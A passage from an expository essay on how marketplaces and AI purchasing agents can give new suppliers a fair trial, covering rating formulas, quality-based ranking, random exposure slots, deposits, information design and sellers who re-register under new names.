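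The same formula also slows down good newcomers. With these settings, a supplier with only five-star reviews needs about 30 of them to overtake a rival that averages 4.8 over 4,000 reviews. A supplier with no reviews is shown with a rating of 4.5, so greedy buyers who know the rival never try it. This agrees with Banihashem and colleagues' theorem that marking down options with short records does not prevent buyers from settling on the worse option.

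Raising the typical score to 4.9 would get the newcomer its first orders, much as credited successes do. A single one-star review would then drop the newcomer to 4.71 with m = 20, below the rival, but only to 4.86 with m = 100, still ahead. But showing 4.9 stars for a seller nobody has used misleads readers. The platform could use the raised score only for ranking and label the seller as new.

### Ranking by quality

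Abeliuk and colleagues estimate a product's quality from the share of people who buy it after trying it. The platform first gathers a small sample, which was ten people per product in their simulations, and then updates the estimate:

estimated quality = (purchases in the sample + later purchases) / (sample size + later trials)

If 6 of the first 10 people to try a product buy it, and then 30 of the next 40 do, its estimated quality is 36/50, or 0.72. A second product with 4 purchases in its first 10 trials and 100 in the next 250 has an estimated quality of 104/260, or 0.40. Ranking by quality puts the first product on top, whereas ranking by sales would favor the second, which has 104 purchases to the first's 36. For a carrier, the equivalent quality estimate is the share of its orders that arrive on time.

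*On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* proves that if the platform knows the products' qualities and always lists them from best to worst, the best product's market share approaches 100 percent. In the paper's 400 simulated runs of a market with 50 songs, the best song always got the most downloads. This ranking reduces unpredictability to close to zero, but it raises inequality toward its maximum.

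A buyer who wants the best carrier may welcome that, but a platform that wants several healthy suppliers should not. Once nobody orders from the runners-up, nobody finds out whether they have improved or the leader has become worse.

A platform that focuses on immediate sales can make the same mistake as a greedy buyer. In the paper's three-product example, the best product has a quality of 0.8 but so little initial appeal that hardly anyone tries it. Putting the second-best product on top yields 0.463 expected purchases from the first visitor, compared with 0.458 when products are ranked by quality. But over two visitors, ranking by quality yields more expected purchases, 0.975 compared with 0.946, because an early purchase of the best product makes it visible to the next visitor.

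The simulations of Abeliuk and colleagues show the same weakness on a larger scale. Their ranking, which maximizes expected sales at each step using estimated quality, usually identified the best song and gave it about ten times as many downloads as any other. When the best songs had the least appealing titles, the ranking no longer singled out the best one, although it still promoted good songs more reliably than a ranking by downloads did. For AI agents, a badly worded product description could have the same effect as an unappealing title.

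### Giving chance a place in the ranking

*Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) proposed moving a small number of little-seen pages to random places in search results, to address the cold start problem that new pages face when search engines rank by popularity. Its mathematical analysis and simulations showed that a modest amount of randomness improved the results people saw over time, while too much filled the results with poor pages.

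A random slot helps less when more newcomers share it. Suppose a marketplace with 100,000 orders a month and 200 new suppliers reserves one place on each results page for a randomly chosen newcomer. If that place attracts 2 percent of all orders, each newcomer gets ten orders a month on average. That is enough to rule out terrible suppliers quickly, but the 96 orders needed to tell 60 percent from 50 percent would take almost ten months.

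A random slot must also lead to orders. A person may click on an unfamiliar link out of curiosity, but an agent that compares track records will read the newcomer's listing, find no reviews and choose another supplier. The slot may also need a choice rule that gives newcomers some credit before they have reviews.

Randomly reordering the whole list is a much weaker measure. Blankenstein and colleagues point out that it can remove a model's preference for a position but not its preference for a particular supplier. The song experiment showed that it does not remove the influence of visible counts either. Raising a model's temperature affects the choice directly, but in Blankenstein and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5, raising it from 0 to 2 lowered the combined bias only from 0.35 to 0.29.

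Blankenstein and colleagues propose choosing at random among interchangeable software tools. A small model, Qwen3-14B, removes the services that can't answer the request, and a program then picks one of the rest with equal probability. With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, the share of calls that would have to move for an even split between services fell from 34 to 11 percent. The share that would have to move for an even split between list positions fell from 42 to 8 percent.

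In a test on 1,000 requests with eight candidate services each, 99.6 percent of the services the filter let through could do the job. It wrongly removed 11 percent of the suitable ones, and 23 percent when only two of the eight were suitable. If many agents used the same filter and it repeatedly removed the same suitable service, none of them could choose that service, however much randomness was added to the later choice.

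This experiment tests single choices, with no record that builds up over time. Choosing at random with equal odds would stop sales counts from influencing the choice, but it would also stop delivery records from doing so. If one supplier delivers 60 percent of orders on time and another delivers 50 percent, random choice causes 50 more late deliveries per 1,000 orders than always using the better supplier. Epsilon-greedy selection with ε = 0.1 causes only 5 more. Random choice is therefore better suited to weather services that return the same forecast than to carriers.

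### First results for new suppliers

The best field evidence for guaranteed exposure comes from video recommendations. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2024) reports experiments on a large short-video platform. An ordinary trial that shows more new videos to one group of users tends to miss the benefit, because once those users' reactions reveal a good video, the software recommends it to the comparison group too. The researchers therefore divided both users and videos into matching groups, so that each group of users could discover only its own videos.

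With more exploration, more new videos eventually found a substantial audience, and having more of these videos improved users' experience in the long run. A marketplace could use the same double division to test guaranteed trials for suppliers. Each trial would be more burdensome than showing someone a new video, because a viewer can swipe away a dull video within seconds, while a firm has to wait for a late parcel.

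Pallais's experiment with first jobs for inexperienced workers is the closest field evidence on suppliers, although there too the employers were people.

*Holos* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which AI agents act as suppliers and bid for tasks. Each agent has a credit score that rises when it succeeds and falls when it fails, and the score includes a base amount so that newcomers do not start from zero. In one simulation of 1,000 periods, an excellent agent and a weak one joined an existing market halfway through. The excellent agent's score rose quickly and it soon received far more tasks than most established agents, while the weak one received few.

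This shows that newcomers can get work under such a system, but not that the base amount is the reason, because the test had no version without it. The tasks were also artificial, with each agent's ability fixed in advance. In another test with excellent, mediocre and malicious agents, the excellent ones ended up with 87.5 percent of the tasks. Nie and colleagues regard the remaining 12.5 percent as useful room for exploration, but it exposes clients to the risk that a malicious agent gets their task.

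A deposit could partly replace a record. In the market simulated by Lei and colleagues, sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers see only the advertised quality. A seller may back a claim with a deposit, which it loses if a buyer shows that the claim was false. Its profit per item is then

profit = price − production cost − deposit (if a buyer proves the claim false)

Suppose a good item sells for $10 and costs $6 to make, while a poor imitation sells for the same price and costs $2. Honest sellers earn $4 per sale and cheats earn $8. If sellers forfeit a $9 deposit whenever a buyer complains successfully, a cheat loses $1 on each of those sales. Honesty is then more profitable as long as more than 44 percent of cheated buyers complain successfully.

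A simulation with GPT-4o playing both buyers and sellers compared a market that relied on ratings alone with one that used deposits. Sellers exploited the weaknesses of the ratings-only market, and deposits reduced the deception. The simulation did not include a newcomer competing with an established rival, but in principle a deposit gives an agent a reason to trust a supplier with no history. Deposits work only for claims that somebody can check, such as a delivery date, and they tie up money that a small supplier may not have.

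### Who pays for the experiment

All these remedies require some buyers to take a risk so that others can learn from the result, but a self-interested buyer prefers to wait. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) proves that a platform can sometimes get buyers to take the risk without paying them if it gives recommendations and withholds the underlying results.

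To see why, suppose an established supplier delivers on time in 50 percent of cases. A newcomer has a 30 percent chance of being good, with an on-time rate of 80 percent, and is otherwise bad, with a rate of 20 percent. Its expected on-time rate is 38 percent, so no buyer wants to be the first to order from it. Suppose also that one order reveals which kind it is, and that 100 buyers arrive without knowing their place in line. The platform recommends the newcomer to the first buyer, and to the other 99 only if the first order shows that it is good.

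A buyer who receives this recommendation knows there is a small chance of being the test case. But most such recommendations come after a successful test, so the newcomer is good with probability 0.98 and has a 79 percent chance of delivering on time, which makes following the advice rational. The 100 buyers together get 58.8 on-time deliveries on average, up from 50. The advice would still be worth following if the platform used up to 42 of the 100 buyers as test cases.

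Papanastasiou, Bimpikis and Savva (2018) reached a similar conclusion about review platforms in *Crowdsourcing Exploration*. Fully accurate information leads every consumer to pick the current favourite, so a platform can raise consumers' total benefit by deliberately sharing less precise information. This works in their model even though consumers understand the policy.

AI agents could undermine such schemes. An agent that reads every review, or notices it is the first to order, can tell when it is the test case and decline. Hiding results also requires a lot of trust in the platform, which could use the same secrecy to favour its own products or the sellers who pay it most.

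Paying the tester is more transparent than blurring information, because the buyer's agent can see the offer and refuse it. In the example, the first buyer's chance of an on-time delivery falls by 12 percentage points. If a late parcel costs the buyer $20, a $2.40 discount makes up for the added risk, while the 8.8 additional on-time deliveries are worth $176 to the group. Papanastasiou and colleagues found that blurring information can still help when payments are possible.

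A company that pools what its clients' agents learn has its own reason to run trials, but each trial would use one client's order to benefit the others. Clients who expect an agent to act only in their interest should know about this in advance and be able to opt out.

### When a failed order is serious

Exploration is easier to defend for packing tape than for medical supplies because failures do less harm. The 96-order trial of a newcomer with a 40 percent success rate causes 9.6 extra failures on average. If each costs $20, the total is about $190, but if each stops a production line at a cost of $50,000, it is $480,000. Trials can also miss rare but serious accidents. After 96 orders without an accident, a buyer can be reasonably confident only that the accident rate is below about 3 percent.

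A buyer can limit exploration to small orders that it can replace, and keep a known supplier in reserve. A platform can also gather evidence before any client takes a risk, for example through inspections or test tasks. If a failed order could injure someone, a buyer may reasonably decide that no trial is worth the risk and accept a more concentrated market.

Refusing to explore is also risky in such cases. If every hospital uses the same supplier because it has the longest record, a fault at that supplier affects all of them at once, and no other firm has enough experience to replace it. Buyers can reduce this risk by giving a second supplier a small, steady share of orders, which is also a form of exploration.

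### Sellers who keep starting over

Old sellers can benefit from any advantage given to newcomers by pretending to be new. In Holos, for example, an agent without any history starts with 15 points (15 percent of a base of 100), then gains points for successes and loses them for failures. An agent whose failures outweigh its successes has fewer than 15 points, so it would gain by registering again under another name. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that Holos is open to fake identities and to agents that conspire to raise one another's scores, and propose deposits as a defence.

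Fake newcomers also take orders away from real ones. In the marketplace with 200 newcomers and a random slot, a seller who registers 200 extra names cuts each honest newcomer's share from ten orders a month to five.

Checking business registrations or bank accounts makes new names harder to obtain. A refundable deposit can remove much of the remaining profit from starting over under a new name. With a credit of four successes, a supplier that delivers 40 percent of its orders on time receives 25 orders on average before buyers drop it. If it earns $3 per order, each new name is worth $75. A platform could therefore ask newcomers for $75 and return the money only to those that buyers still use after, say, 200 orders. The bad supplier would then gain nothing on average by starting over. A good newcomer that delivers 60 percent of its orders on time would lose its deposit about 13 percent of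 the time, at an average cost of about $10.

A seller only slightly worse than its rival would last longer under each name and could still make money this way. At a success rate of 45 percent, it would get 50 orders and earn $150. Doubling the deposit would stop this seller too, but would also double the amount an honest newcomer needs before its first sale.
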